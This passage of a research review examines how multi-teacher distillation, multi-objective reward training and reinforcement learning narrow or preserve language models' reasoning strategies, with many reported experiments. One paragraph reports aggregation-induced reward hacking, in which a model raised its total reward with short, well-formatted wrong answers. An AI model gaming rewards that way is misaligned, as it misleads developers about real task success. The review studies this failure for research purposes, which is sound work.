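The last case is the clearest failure to combine skills. The student improved at coding and at long documents separately, but made no progress on long coding problems, where its two teachers scored 50 and 58.

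These comparisons show that a high score in each domain is a poor guide to performance on a prompt that belongs to two domains. Ordinary MOPD sends such a prompt to only one specialist. The comparisons do not show that distillation destroyed an ability to combine skills, because the teachers were stronger models from outside the student's own training, and the student may never have had their ability on the combined tasks.

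### Whether different reasoning survives on the same question

Consolidating specialists into one model can preserve their competence in each domain. In *Branch and Consolidate*, the final student achieved at least 98.9% of each specialist's score in that specialist's domain. Xie and colleagues recovered nearly all of the gain by several methods.

None of these studies shows that the student keeps different ways of reasoning about the same question. Sending each prompt to only one specialist prevents the student from learning a compromise between teachers, but the student also never learns a second specialist's approach to that prompt. A student could reach a recovery rate of 100% while using only one method for each question.

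Chang and colleagues come closest to showing that strengths from several specialists can coexist within one domain. Their student scored 57.1 on tasks about physical space and objects, while the domain's own specialist scored 56.0. Other specialists outperformed that specialist on two of the domain's four benchmarks. Merging kept much of their advantage, and distillation then improved the student where the domain's own specialist was strongest. But these strengths apply to different sets of questions. Each model gave only one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next token, so the experiment could not measure variety on a single question.

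Some studies of on-policy distillation do measure coverage, but they use a single teacher rather than several specialists. In *SCOPE* (2026), ordinary on-policy distillation raised a small model's pass@1 but lowered its pass@32 from 76.5% to 75.0%. In *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026), students gained in pass@1, but their pass@16 remained well below the teacher's. A modified method closed much of the gap. Neither result shows how many methods the students used.

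*Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026) trains teachers from one base model to have different strengths, by focusing each new round of reinforcement learning on problems that the earlier teachers do not yet cover. The paper warns that combining the teachers can weaken preferences that only the best teacher for a problem holds, and it adds a step to preserve them. The teachers still differ mainly in which problems they can solve, not in how they solve the same problem.

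A direct test could use two specialists that solve the same geometry problems, one usually using coordinates and the other usually using classical proof. After distillation, researchers could sort the student's correct solutions by approach, as Lee and colleagues did. The outcome is hard to predict because it depends on how the specialists' probabilities combine. If one specialist starts with coordinates with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and both otherwise start with classical proof, the geometric mean gives the two methods equal weight. The student would then keep both methods, if each specialist continues whichever method the student has begun. But if both specialists also give some probability to a third opening, the student could learn to use that opening almost exclusively. Sending each problem to a randomly chosen specialist would not avoid this, because the student's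 average loss would be the same as if both had graded every response.

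## Experiments with models trained on several objectives

Mathematics and code specialists mostly receive different prompts, so one model can often keep the strengths of both. Objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness apply to every prompt, and a change that improves an answer on one objective can make it worse on the other. Groups of people with different values can likewise disagree about whether a change improves an answer.

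### Where the objectives are kept

A developer can keep objectives separate in several ways. The reward model, which scores answers during training, can have a separate head for each objective. The developer can also train a separate policy for each objective, or a single policy that takes the desired weights as an input, such as 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness.

Separate scores don't guarantee varied behaviour, because most training methods add them up with fixed weights and favour the answers with the highest total. Suppose three policies score as follows on two objectives:

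| Policy | First objective | Second objective | Total with equal weights | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If the first objective has weight w and the second has 1 − w, the totals are w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.45 for C. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so C never has the highest total. A rule that maximizes the lower of the two scores selects C.

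C loses its advantage if the policy can randomize. Tossing a coin between A and B averages 0.5 on each objective, which beats C on both. But every answer scores zero on one objective, so the coin toss is a poor substitute for C if each answer has to be acceptable to everyone.

The KL penalty described earlier makes the choice only slightly less abrupt. If A and B are equally likely before training and β is 0.01, raising the first weight from 0.50 to 0.55 makes A about 22,000 times as likely as B.

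### Heads that stay distinct

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether heads measure different things in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*. Two teacher models scored answers for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. Five small heads learned to predict these scores from the internal activity of one frozen model, which amounts to distilling the teachers' judgments into separate outputs.

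The researchers took 200 good answers and damaged one quality at a time. The score from the head for that quality always fell the most on average, by between 0.14 points (coverage) and 0.93 points (clarity) on a five-point scale. But the heads were not independent, since edits that damaged clarity also lowered the compliance score by 0.86 points.

The final reward is the average of the five scores. An answer with 5 for accuracy and 1 for clarity therefore ties with one with those scores reversed, if the other three are equal. A single head trained to predict the average ranked answers almost as well as the separate heads. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the single head had 65.9% accuracy over four benchmarks and the separate heads had 66.0%. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67.0% and 68.1%. The heads trained independently on a frozen body, so the experiment doesn't show whether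 they would stay distinct if they adjusted it together.

*reward-lens* (2026) compares the internal components of two released reward models. For each of four qualities, it lists the ten components that contribute most to the score. In Skywork, which gives a single score, the lists for different qualities overlapped by 0.82 to 1.00, where 1 means identical lists. In ArmoRM, which predicts several attributes, they overlapped by 0.43 to 0.67. Training on several objectives may have kept the components used for different qualities more separate, but other differences between the two models could also explain the lower overlap.

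*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) analyses heads that share one underlying network and assumes that their combined scores rise with people's overall preference. This assumption is plausible when the heads score clarity and accuracy, but not when they score the preferences of two groups that want opposite answers.

### What adding rewards does to training

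Many developers use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With several objectives, they usually add up each answer's rewards and then normalize the totals within the group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information, using a case with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. Six pairs of totals are possible, but they produce only two training signals. An answer that passes both tests gets no more credit than one that passes a single test when the other answer in the group fails both.

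Normalizing each reward before adding them keeps three signals and doubles the credit for passing both tests. But if one answer scores (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), each answer's normalized rewards still cancel, so training favours neither. Liu and colleagues also found that a model often maximizes the easiest reward whatever its weight. They got better results by granting the easy reward only to answers that met a threshold on the harder one.

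Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, observed a model settling on one combination of rewards. They trained it on mathematics problems with equal weights for correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The model was now producing mostly short, well-formatted wrong answers, which left training with few correct answers to reinforce.

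Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with fixed reward weights lowered its average accuracy on three benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%. Training with weights that shifted automatically towards lagging, unstable or stagnant rewards instead raised accuracy to 60.7%, but the model followed the required format only 70.2% of the time, compared with 94.4% under fixed weights.

Extra rewards can also keep training going after an accuracy reward stops distinguishing between answers. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training on the accuracy reward alone broke down at that point, while training on several rewards continued. Several rewards help only if they measure different things, because rewards that all track correctness stop distinguishing between answers at the same time.

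Objectives may also conflict within a single update. Suppose a model has two weights, and one objective improves fastest in the direction (4, 1) and the other in the direction (−1, 1). A step along their sum, (3, 2), makes the second objective worse, although a step along (0, 1) would improve both. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that corrects for such conflicts during training. It achieved better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarization and safety tasks with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. However, a better trade-off means higher scores, which a model can achieve with one uniform style of answer.

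### Merging policies trained on different rewards

Training a separate policy for each reward avoids these conflicts until the policies have to be combined. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained copies of the same model on different rewards and then averaged their weights. Changing the proportions in the average moves the merged model from one reward towards another without further training, whereas the usual alternative requires a new training run for every weighted sum of rewards.

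In one test, LLaMA-7B summarized news articles, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The researchers measured the area between each method's scores and an ideal point, so smaller was better. The soups scored 0.367 and the separately trained models 0.340. On Reddit posts, the soups did slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186. The soups needed only two training runs, so they came close to matching a whole series of runs.

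Rame and colleagues assume that a merged policy scores at least as high on each reward as the weighted average of the original policies' scores. They tested this assumption but could not prove it in general. If it held for A and B in the earlier example, an equal merge would score at least 0.5 on both objectives without a coin toss. As with other merges, the assumption is most plausible for models that have stayed close to a shared starting point. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that very different specialists can merge into a policy that performs poorly on every objective.

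*MapReduce LoRA* (2025) reports how merged image models change with the proportions of the models combined. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text raised its score for that skill from 0.601 to 0.934, while its score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts, stayed at 0.68. A merge of this model with 40% of a version trained for GenEval scored 0.864 for text, keeping 79% of the gain, and 0.78 on GenEval.

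Each merged model has a single balance between the rewards, so a developer who wants to offer other balances has to keep the original policies.

### One policy with adjustable weights

A policy that takes the desired objective weights as input can learn different behaviour for each weighting. Conflicting targets are then paired with different inputs, much as domain labels separate prompts for different specialists.

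Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before each prompt and trained LLaMA-2-7B on rewards weighted in the same proportions. They asked the trained model which animals to hunt for fun. It listed animals when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about laws and licences when the weights were equal, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness.

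The weights used in training affect how much of this range the model learns. Mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but with humour and helpfulness the range of trade-offs collapsed. The researchers' method, MAESTRO, therefore concentrates training on the weights on which the policy currently performs worst. On all three pairs of objectives, it covered a larger area of score combinations than rewarded soups. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it took 8.95 GPU-hours, compared with 18.53 for rewarded soups and 101.94 for eleven separately trained policies. Since MAESTRO maximizes a weighted sum at every setting, adjusting the weights still can't produce a policy like C.

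Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, combine adjustable weights with separate modules. Their method, LambdaMix, gives each objective an adapter, which is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model:

W(λ) = W₀ + c Σ λₜ ΔWₜ

Here W₀ is the frozen model's weights, ΔWₜ is the change from the adapter for objective t, λₜ is the stated weight for that objective, and c is a constant. During training, λ sets both how the adapters are mixed to generate an answer and how much each reward counts in scoring it.

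To find out whether both uses of λ mattered, Karouzos and Aletras fixed one or both at equal weights while training Qwen3.5-9B. They then tested every version at the same eleven settings and recorded the difference between its highest and lowest average scores:

| What varied during training | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter mix and reward weights | 1.931 | 1.982 |
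| Adapter mix only | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward weights only | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 0.117 | 0.169 |

All four versions had two adapters, but in three of them behaviour barely changed from one setting to another. Separate modules produced distinct behaviour only when different mixes were trained to do different things. Similarly, Hydra's separate heads disagreed little on photographs.

LambdaMix's ranges were also much wider than those of a policy given the weights in its prompt, which were 0.300 and 0.379. On Olmo 3 7B, however, a system that routed between separately trained adapters covered a larger area of score combinations than LambdaMix did.

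### Groups that want different answers

Adjustable weights help only if someone sets them for each user. A developer who releases one fixed policy has to settle disagreements between groups during training.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. If ten people prefer one answer to another 90% of the time and an eleventh prefers it 10% of the time, the average is 83%, which doesn't show that one of them usually prefers the other answer.

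Reinforcement learning can then magnify the majority's preference. If both answers start equally likely, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 gives the favoured answer 83% of the time. With β = 0.1, it favours that answer by about six million to one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this kind of amplification "preference collapse".

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the damage using two groups of people simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the second group's preferences with 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy fell to 42.0% for the second group and rose from 66.8% to 71.6% for the first.

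Their remedy trains two reward models and assigns each person to the one that better predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on the people assigned to it and repeats the process. By the fourth round, it had sorted all the simulated people correctly. A single policy then trains against both reward models, with each update aimed at the group currently worse off.

In one test, GPT-4 compared the resulting policy's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. The resulting policy won 57.5% of the comparisons when judged by the first group's preferences and 60.0% when judged by the second's. With a single reward model and a ten-to-one imbalance, the win rates were 55.1% and 45.1%.

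The theoretical limit that the paper calls an impossibility applies only to a single reward model, and the proposed remedy still produces a single policy. The remedy also compares the groups' average rewards, so in the earlier example it would rank the coin toss between A and B above policy C, even though every answer from the coin toss would fail one of the groups.

Later work looks at other stages where a minority's preferences can disappear. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers a developer who can collect only a limited amount of feedback. Maximizing the average benefit can leave some groups' basic requirements unmet, even when that amount of feedback would be enough to meet everyone's. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports that choosing one winning answer can hide others that people also support.

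*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The distribution distinguishes an answer that half the population loves and half hates from one that everybody finds mediocre. It doesn't identify who disagrees, so a developer would need further information to serve each group.

### Separate modules or one adjustable model

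The system in *Modular Pluralism* (2024) keeps a separate model for each community. Six small models, trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media, write comments for a larger model. The larger model can summarize the comments, follow the one that best fits a requested viewpoint, or estimate answer probabilities from each comment and average them, weighting each by its community's share of the population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) still divides the field into the same three approaches, and adds that developers should state whose judgments define success.

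In one test, models judged whether a given value supported an action, opposed it or could do either. With ChatGPT as the main model, the full system reached 68.7% accuracy, averaged over the three kinds of answer. ChatGPT alone reached 53.9%, and a version that used only one community model per question reached 45.4%. The developer can add a model for a neglected community without retraining the others. But the main model writes the final answer, so a community's view may not reach the user even if its model is kept.

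Some researchers think separate modules are necessary. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) favours systems of several models because a single reward can let dominant groups suppress minority views. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that there are limits to how pluralistic any single final model can be. *One Model for All* (2026) argues instead that one policy with adjustable weights can do better than several models while using fewer resources to train and store.

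The experiments don't fully support either side. MAESTRO produced a wide range of behaviour without separate modules, while the restricted versions of LambdaMix had separate modules but produced hardly any range. Accepting weights as an input doesn't guarantee a wide range either. When Karouzos and Aletras tested the method from *One Model for All* on rewriting comments, changing the weights moved its score for keeping the original wording by only 0.004, compared with 0.055 for a version of LambdaMix.

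Few experiments test whether particular groups' preferences remain distinguishable after joint training, and there is even less evidence about distillation. Wang and colleagues' scoring heads come close to testing this, but they distil judgments about answers, and no policy has to act on those judgments separately. A more direct test would train one policy for each of two groups that disagree, then distil both into one student. The student can in principle reproduce both policies if the prompt names the group. Otherwise it has to blend them or alternate between them, depending on the loss.

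Much of the dispute is about whether people's differences can be expressed as weights on known objectives. Weights could plausibly capture the preferences of someone who wants slightly more caution and less detail. They are less likely to work for a community whose idea of a harmful answer differs from the reward model's, because changing the weight on harmlessness would only make the policy follow the reward model's definition more or less strictly. Such a community would need its own reward or training data, though not necessarily its own model.

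## What further training does to the range of reasoning

A model can also lose strategies through further training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually raises accuracy, but it typically gives every correct solution the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour keeping more than one method.

### Higher accuracy, lower coverage

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of training. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and other models on programming and visual problems. The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models generally overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts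 per problem.

They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through 450 steps of GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, testing it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
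| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the accuracy gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when coverage hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by 3.2 points and coverage fell by 4.4, so stopping at step 150 would have avoided most of the drop in coverage in this run.

In another comparison, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. Its base model solved those 19 and four more. Coverage improved slightly when the trained models sampled at a temperature high enough to match the base models' entropy, but a gap remained, so lower entropy was only part of the cause.

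### Lucky guesses, longer training and different recipes

The main reply is that coverage counts correct answers even when the reasoning behind them is faulty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that base models often reach correct answers this way. They counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was correct and a judge model accepted the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva.

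Their explanation assumes that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the faulty half do so 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.6, so sound solutions average 0.3 above it and faulty ones 0.3 below. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common. But two sound methods with the same success rate receive the same average reward, so this argument does not show that both will survive.

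Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model also caught up on programming problems, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Longer training has produced mixed results. Wen and colleagues report that prolonged training in the ProRL experiments produced new patterns of reasoning but also reduced coverage. By contrast, AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained on mathematics and code, improved on its starting model's coverage for k up to 1,024. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems, called a curriculum, can also extend a model's abilities beyond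 those of its base model.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, compared two training recipes on six mathematics benchmarks. They measured variety by the entropy of the first calculation in a solution, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 |
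| Olmo 3 7B after imitation | 44.7% | 78.1% | 1.19 |
| Olmo 3 7B after preference training | 50.8% | 78.4% | 1.27 |
| Olmo 3 7B after reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 82.8% | 1.14 |

Reinforcement learning can raise coverage without much narrowing of a model's opening steps. It increased Olmo's coverage by 4.4 points and reduced its variety only slightly. Qwen's coverage at 64 attempts didn't fall, but the entropy in its first calculations dropped by 30%. The two models differ in their data, base models and training stages, so the comparison doesn't show which difference preserved Olmo's variety.

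### How one strategy comes to dominate

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch so that they knew the models' strategies in advance. The training data contained mathematics solutions in two styles of code, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, and in ordinary prose. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K made a model with 150 million parameters write almost entirely in the TinyGSM style within one pass through the problems. Its coverage at 64 attempts also fell slightly by the end of training.

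The format that dominated after further training was usually the most accurate one at the start, but not always. In one run, a model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, then switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. When the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in its original training data was doubled, the model switched to that style instead, even though its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate at the start, and its overall accuracy fell. A billion-parameter model trained on all three formats ended up using prose most often, although prose had been its least common format.

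This goes further than expected at the ideal optimum, which keeps the original odds between equally rewarded solutions. One format could then account for nearly all outputs only if the others had almost never worked.

The training process can supply the extra push. In a simple model with one adjustable score for each method, the average update to a method's score is proportional to

p × (R − R̄)

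where p is the method's current probability, R is its reward and R̄ is the average reward. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 45% of the time and by geometry 5% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. The average reward is 0.5, so algebra's score rises in proportion to 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, and geometry's in proportion to 0.025. Algebra gets nine times the increase for the same reward, which makes it still more common in the next round.

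Chance makes a rare method harder to recover, because a method that does not appear in the samples cannot earn a reward. A method with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 samples. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) likewise find that ordinary reinforcement learning rarely recovers a method once it has become too rare in the samples. This feedback could plausibly explain why the model that Lee and colleagues examined lost some approaches.

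d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the loss with ModeBench, a set of problems with several correct solutions. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it represents, so differences in wording don't count. In some tasks, such as colouring a graph, the solutions are different valid answers. In others, such as algebra, they are different routes to one answer.

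Their main measure is the chance that two correct samples represent different solutions. Unlike coverage, it does not automatically rise with accuracy. For Qwen2.5-3B, it fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of task and three reinforcement-learning objectives. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

They also tested seven of the strongest commercial and open models available in mid-2026. These answered 99.1% of questions correctly, but two correct samples differed only 23% of the time. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters answered only 27% of questions correctly, but two of its correct samples differed 57% of the time. These results do not show that reinforcement learning made the large models less varied, because the test did not include versions of them from before that stage.

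### Self-distillation from sampled solutions

On-policy self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) examines a version in which the model first writes several solutions and a checker identifies the correct ones. The teacher, a copy of the model, then receives the problem and one correct solution, while the student receives only the problem.

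The teacher tends to prefer solutions that resemble the one in its prompt, and common methods appear there most often. Nicolicioiu and colleagues derive the effect on the best policy, assuming a fixed teacher and a KL penalty of strength β. For two correct solutions a and b,

new odds = old odds × exp[(Iₐ − I_b) / (1 + β)]

Here, *I* is the average increase in a solution's log-probability when the teacher sees a correct example. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, equal rewards would leave the odds unchanged.

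For instance, suppose algebra is nine times as likely as geometry, so 90% of the examples use algebra. Each algebra example multiplies the teacher's odds of using algebra by four, and each geometry example divides them by four. With no KL penalty, the new odds are 9 × 4^(0.9 − 0.1), or about 27 to 1. With β = 1, they are about 16 to 1. If the examples in the next round come from this student, even more of them will use algebra.

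A toy problem shows the same process. It has 100 possible actions in four equal blocks, and actions in the first and third blocks earn the same reward. GRPO with a KL penalty kept both rewarded blocks at every nonzero penalty strength tested. Self-distillation kept only the block that the starting policy slightly favoured, whatever the penalty strength. However, the researchers built the toy teacher to favour actions close to its example, so the result shows the effect of such a preference but not how strong the preference is in a language model.

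They therefore trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs. Several chains of nodes led to a target, and each chain consisted of related words, such as birds or fruits. Some chains were shorter and easier to follow. The self-distilled model was accurate on familiar graphs, but it used fewer kinds of chain than models trained by GRPO did. It also failed on a test in which a missing link blocked some routes.

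Students still used few kinds of reasoning chain even when the teacher's examples came from other models with different amounts of variety. In the formula, an even mix of examples could cancel the preference for algebra, so the real training process must have added other biases. The teacher may have changed along with the student, whereas the derivation holds it fixed.

### What the Qwen3-8B figures compare

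Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained two larger models on multiple-choice science questions. These are the averages over four subjects, with either one or three correct examples guiding each student solution:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation, one example | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation, three examples | 73.4% | 78.5% |
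| Olmo 3 7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B, self-distillation, one example | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, self-distillation, three examples | 68.7% | 75.3% |

In the original Qwen experiment, a model trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO) scored 71.9% on pass@1 and 83.6% on pass@16, while a separate model trained by self-distillation with three examples scored 73.4% and 78.5%. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) mistakenly cites these differences as changes during self-distillation. The figures show that self-distillation produced lower coverage than reinforcement learning, but not that coverage fell below its level before training.

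The difference in pass@1 is also small compared with the variation between training runs, but the difference in pass@16 is much larger. Part of the coverage gap could come from lucky guesses, because the questions are multiple-choice. The graph experiment is better evidence of lost strategies because it counts the routes directly.

### More token entropy, fewer solutions

On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy but lower coverage than those trained by GRPO. This can happen because token entropy also includes variation in wording.

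A model can have higher token entropy than another while using fewer methods. For example, two models might each write 100-token solutions. The first uses algebra or geometry with equal probability, and that choice determines the rest of its text, so its whole solution has one bit of entropy, an average of 0.01 bits per token. The second always uses algebra but has two equally likely wordings at each of 20 positions, so its solution has 20 bits, or 0.2 per token, which is 20 times as much as the first.

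In the graph experiment too, entropy did not distinguish ordinary GRPO from a version that rewarded variety, although the second version used clearly more kinds of chain.

The loss used in self-distillation can also raise entropy. In *E2-OPSD*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained students with forward KL towards a teacher that was given the reference solution. The students' entropy rose above the teacher's and stayed there. *E2-OPSD* attributes this partly to the teacher, whose predictions are confident along its own route to the known answer but less certain when it continues the student's text. Forward KL then spreads the student's probability further, as expected from Zucchet and Linderman's rule for a student that cannot match its teacher.

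Liu and colleagues' remedy gives the teacher a solved problem similar to the current one, but not the current answer. It also switches from forward to reverse KL wherever the student is more uncertain than the teacher. Average accuracy in mathematics was up to 4.3 points higher than with ordinary self-distillation. The gain suggests that some of the extra entropy was not useful, but accuracy does not show whether the students used more methods.

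Robert and Qader describe another way an informed teacher can narrow reasoning. A teacher that already has the answer gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often precede a change of approach. The student may then learn to continue with its first approach when it should reconsider. In one study they cite, self-distillation with extra information lowered the average accuracy of some reasoning models by up to 17%.

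### Training on outputs that nobody has checked

Repeatedly training a model on its own text can remove rare methods even without a reward. Suppose a model uses geometry in 1% of solutions and the next version trains only on 100 of its solutions. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 uses geometry. If the next version loses the method completely, training on later samples can't restore it. Robert and Qader describe this as model collapse, in which rare outputs vanish first and the rest gradually become more alike. They also cite work showing that keeping the original data alongside the generated text limits the collapse.

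The problem gets worse when training also uses an answer's frequency to judge whether it is correct. *MS-TTRL* (2026) considers problems with several valid answers and no reliable checker. A common method is to treat the model's most frequent answers as correct, but valid answers can also be rare. Rewarding frequent answers suppresses the rare valid ones, and rewarding rare answers instead also encourages mistakes. Methods that reward rare correct answers usually avoid this conflict by assuming a reliable checker exists.

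### Rewarding variety and replaying rare solutions

When a checker is available, training can directly favour rare correct methods. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. In the earlier example, a correct algebraic solution would receive 1/0.45, or about 2.2, and a correct geometric one 1/0.05, or 20. Subtracting the average reward over all attempts, which is 2, leaves about 0.22 and 18. The updates to the two methods' scores are therefore proportional to 0.45 × 0.22 ≈ 0.1 and 0.05 × 18 = 0.9. The probability of geometry rises to match that of algebra, and the updates stop when each reaches 50%. The calculation requires a way to recognise which solutions share a method.

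Nicolicioiu and colleagues added a simpler bonus to GRPO. The bonus for each solution depended on how many of the model's other solutions to the same graph used entirely different kinds of chain. This substantially increased variety and improved performance on the test with blocked routes. A similar bonus for mathematics would need a reliable way to tell approaches apart.

Replay keeps a rare solution in training after the model has stopped producing it. In the method from d'Aliberti and colleagues, called Re:Max, a buffer stores one correct example of each solution that the model finds. Training then regularly minimizes

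L = −(1/n) Σ log π(eᵢ | x) / lengthᵢ

where e₁ to eₙ are the stored examples for problem x. Every stored solution has the same weight, whether the model found it once or a thousand times.

On the easiest level of ModeBench, Re:Max raised a small Qwen model's pass@8 by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO, a standard method. It also raised the effective number of solutions, which adjusts for how evenly the model uses them, by a factor of 1.9. In graph colouring, replaying examples with equal weight gave about 0.6 more solutions per problem than replaying them in proportion to how often the model found them.

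Re:Max needs no additional samples but adds a training update on up to 16 stored examples for each problem it revisits. It cannot preserve a solution that the model never finds. The gains also shrink on harder problems. On the second level, adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the effective number of graph colourings from 1.04 to only 1.55.

Li and colleagues instead store varied solutions from the base model and replay them only when training is suppressing them. Their method, TAR, balanced accuracy and variety better than the other methods they tested on six mathematics benchmarks. *EliteReplay* (2026) also keeps an archive of different solutions. Its model produced 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question, compared with 6.2 for a competing method, and had the highest pass@128.

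A KL penalty can also protect variety, but the results are inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues found that a tenfold stronger penalty preserved some prose solutions and kept pass@64 stable, with similar single-attempt accuracy. Yue and colleagues found that adding a weak penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' tests, stronger penalties preserved more variety but lowered pass@8. Replay offered a better trade-off on average across the three kinds of task where they could measure the starting model's variety. The penalty did better on Python and meal-planning problems, where the starting model was already varied.

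Robert and Qader describe a more selective approach, DPH-RL. It uses forward KL or a related divergence to keep the model close to its earlier policy on problems it could already solve, and removes that constraint on the rest. This protects existing solutions while leaving the model free to search for solutions to the other problems.

### Bringing lost strategies back

Sampling more answers from a model often recovers few additional solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 answers per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026. The number of different solutions levelled off far below the number known to exist. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, the model produced between one and four. Combining answers from two independent models recovered more solutions than either model alone, because the two models produced different ones.

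Zhou and Li tested whether a model can still carry out strategies it no longer chooses. They used number puzzles for which a program could list every valid solution. Between steps 50 and 275 of reinforcement learning, a Qwen2.5-3B model's pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of valid solutions that appeared in 320 samples fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

The researchers supplied the first number and operation for 28 opening moves that had disappeared from those samples. The later model then completed a valid solution about as often as the earlier model (52.9% versus 47.5% of the time). Training had made these openings rare, but the model could still continue from them. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recovered coverage by varying the first token.

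Supplying an opening is also a hint, because the program chose moves that could lead to a solution. Zhou and Li therefore tested methods that don't require knowing a valid opening, drawing 64 samples for each of 100 puzzles:

| Method | pass@1 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Prompting for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Higher temperature | 26.4% | 12.7% |
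| Mixing some of the later layers with earlier weights | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Taking half the samples from the earlier model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

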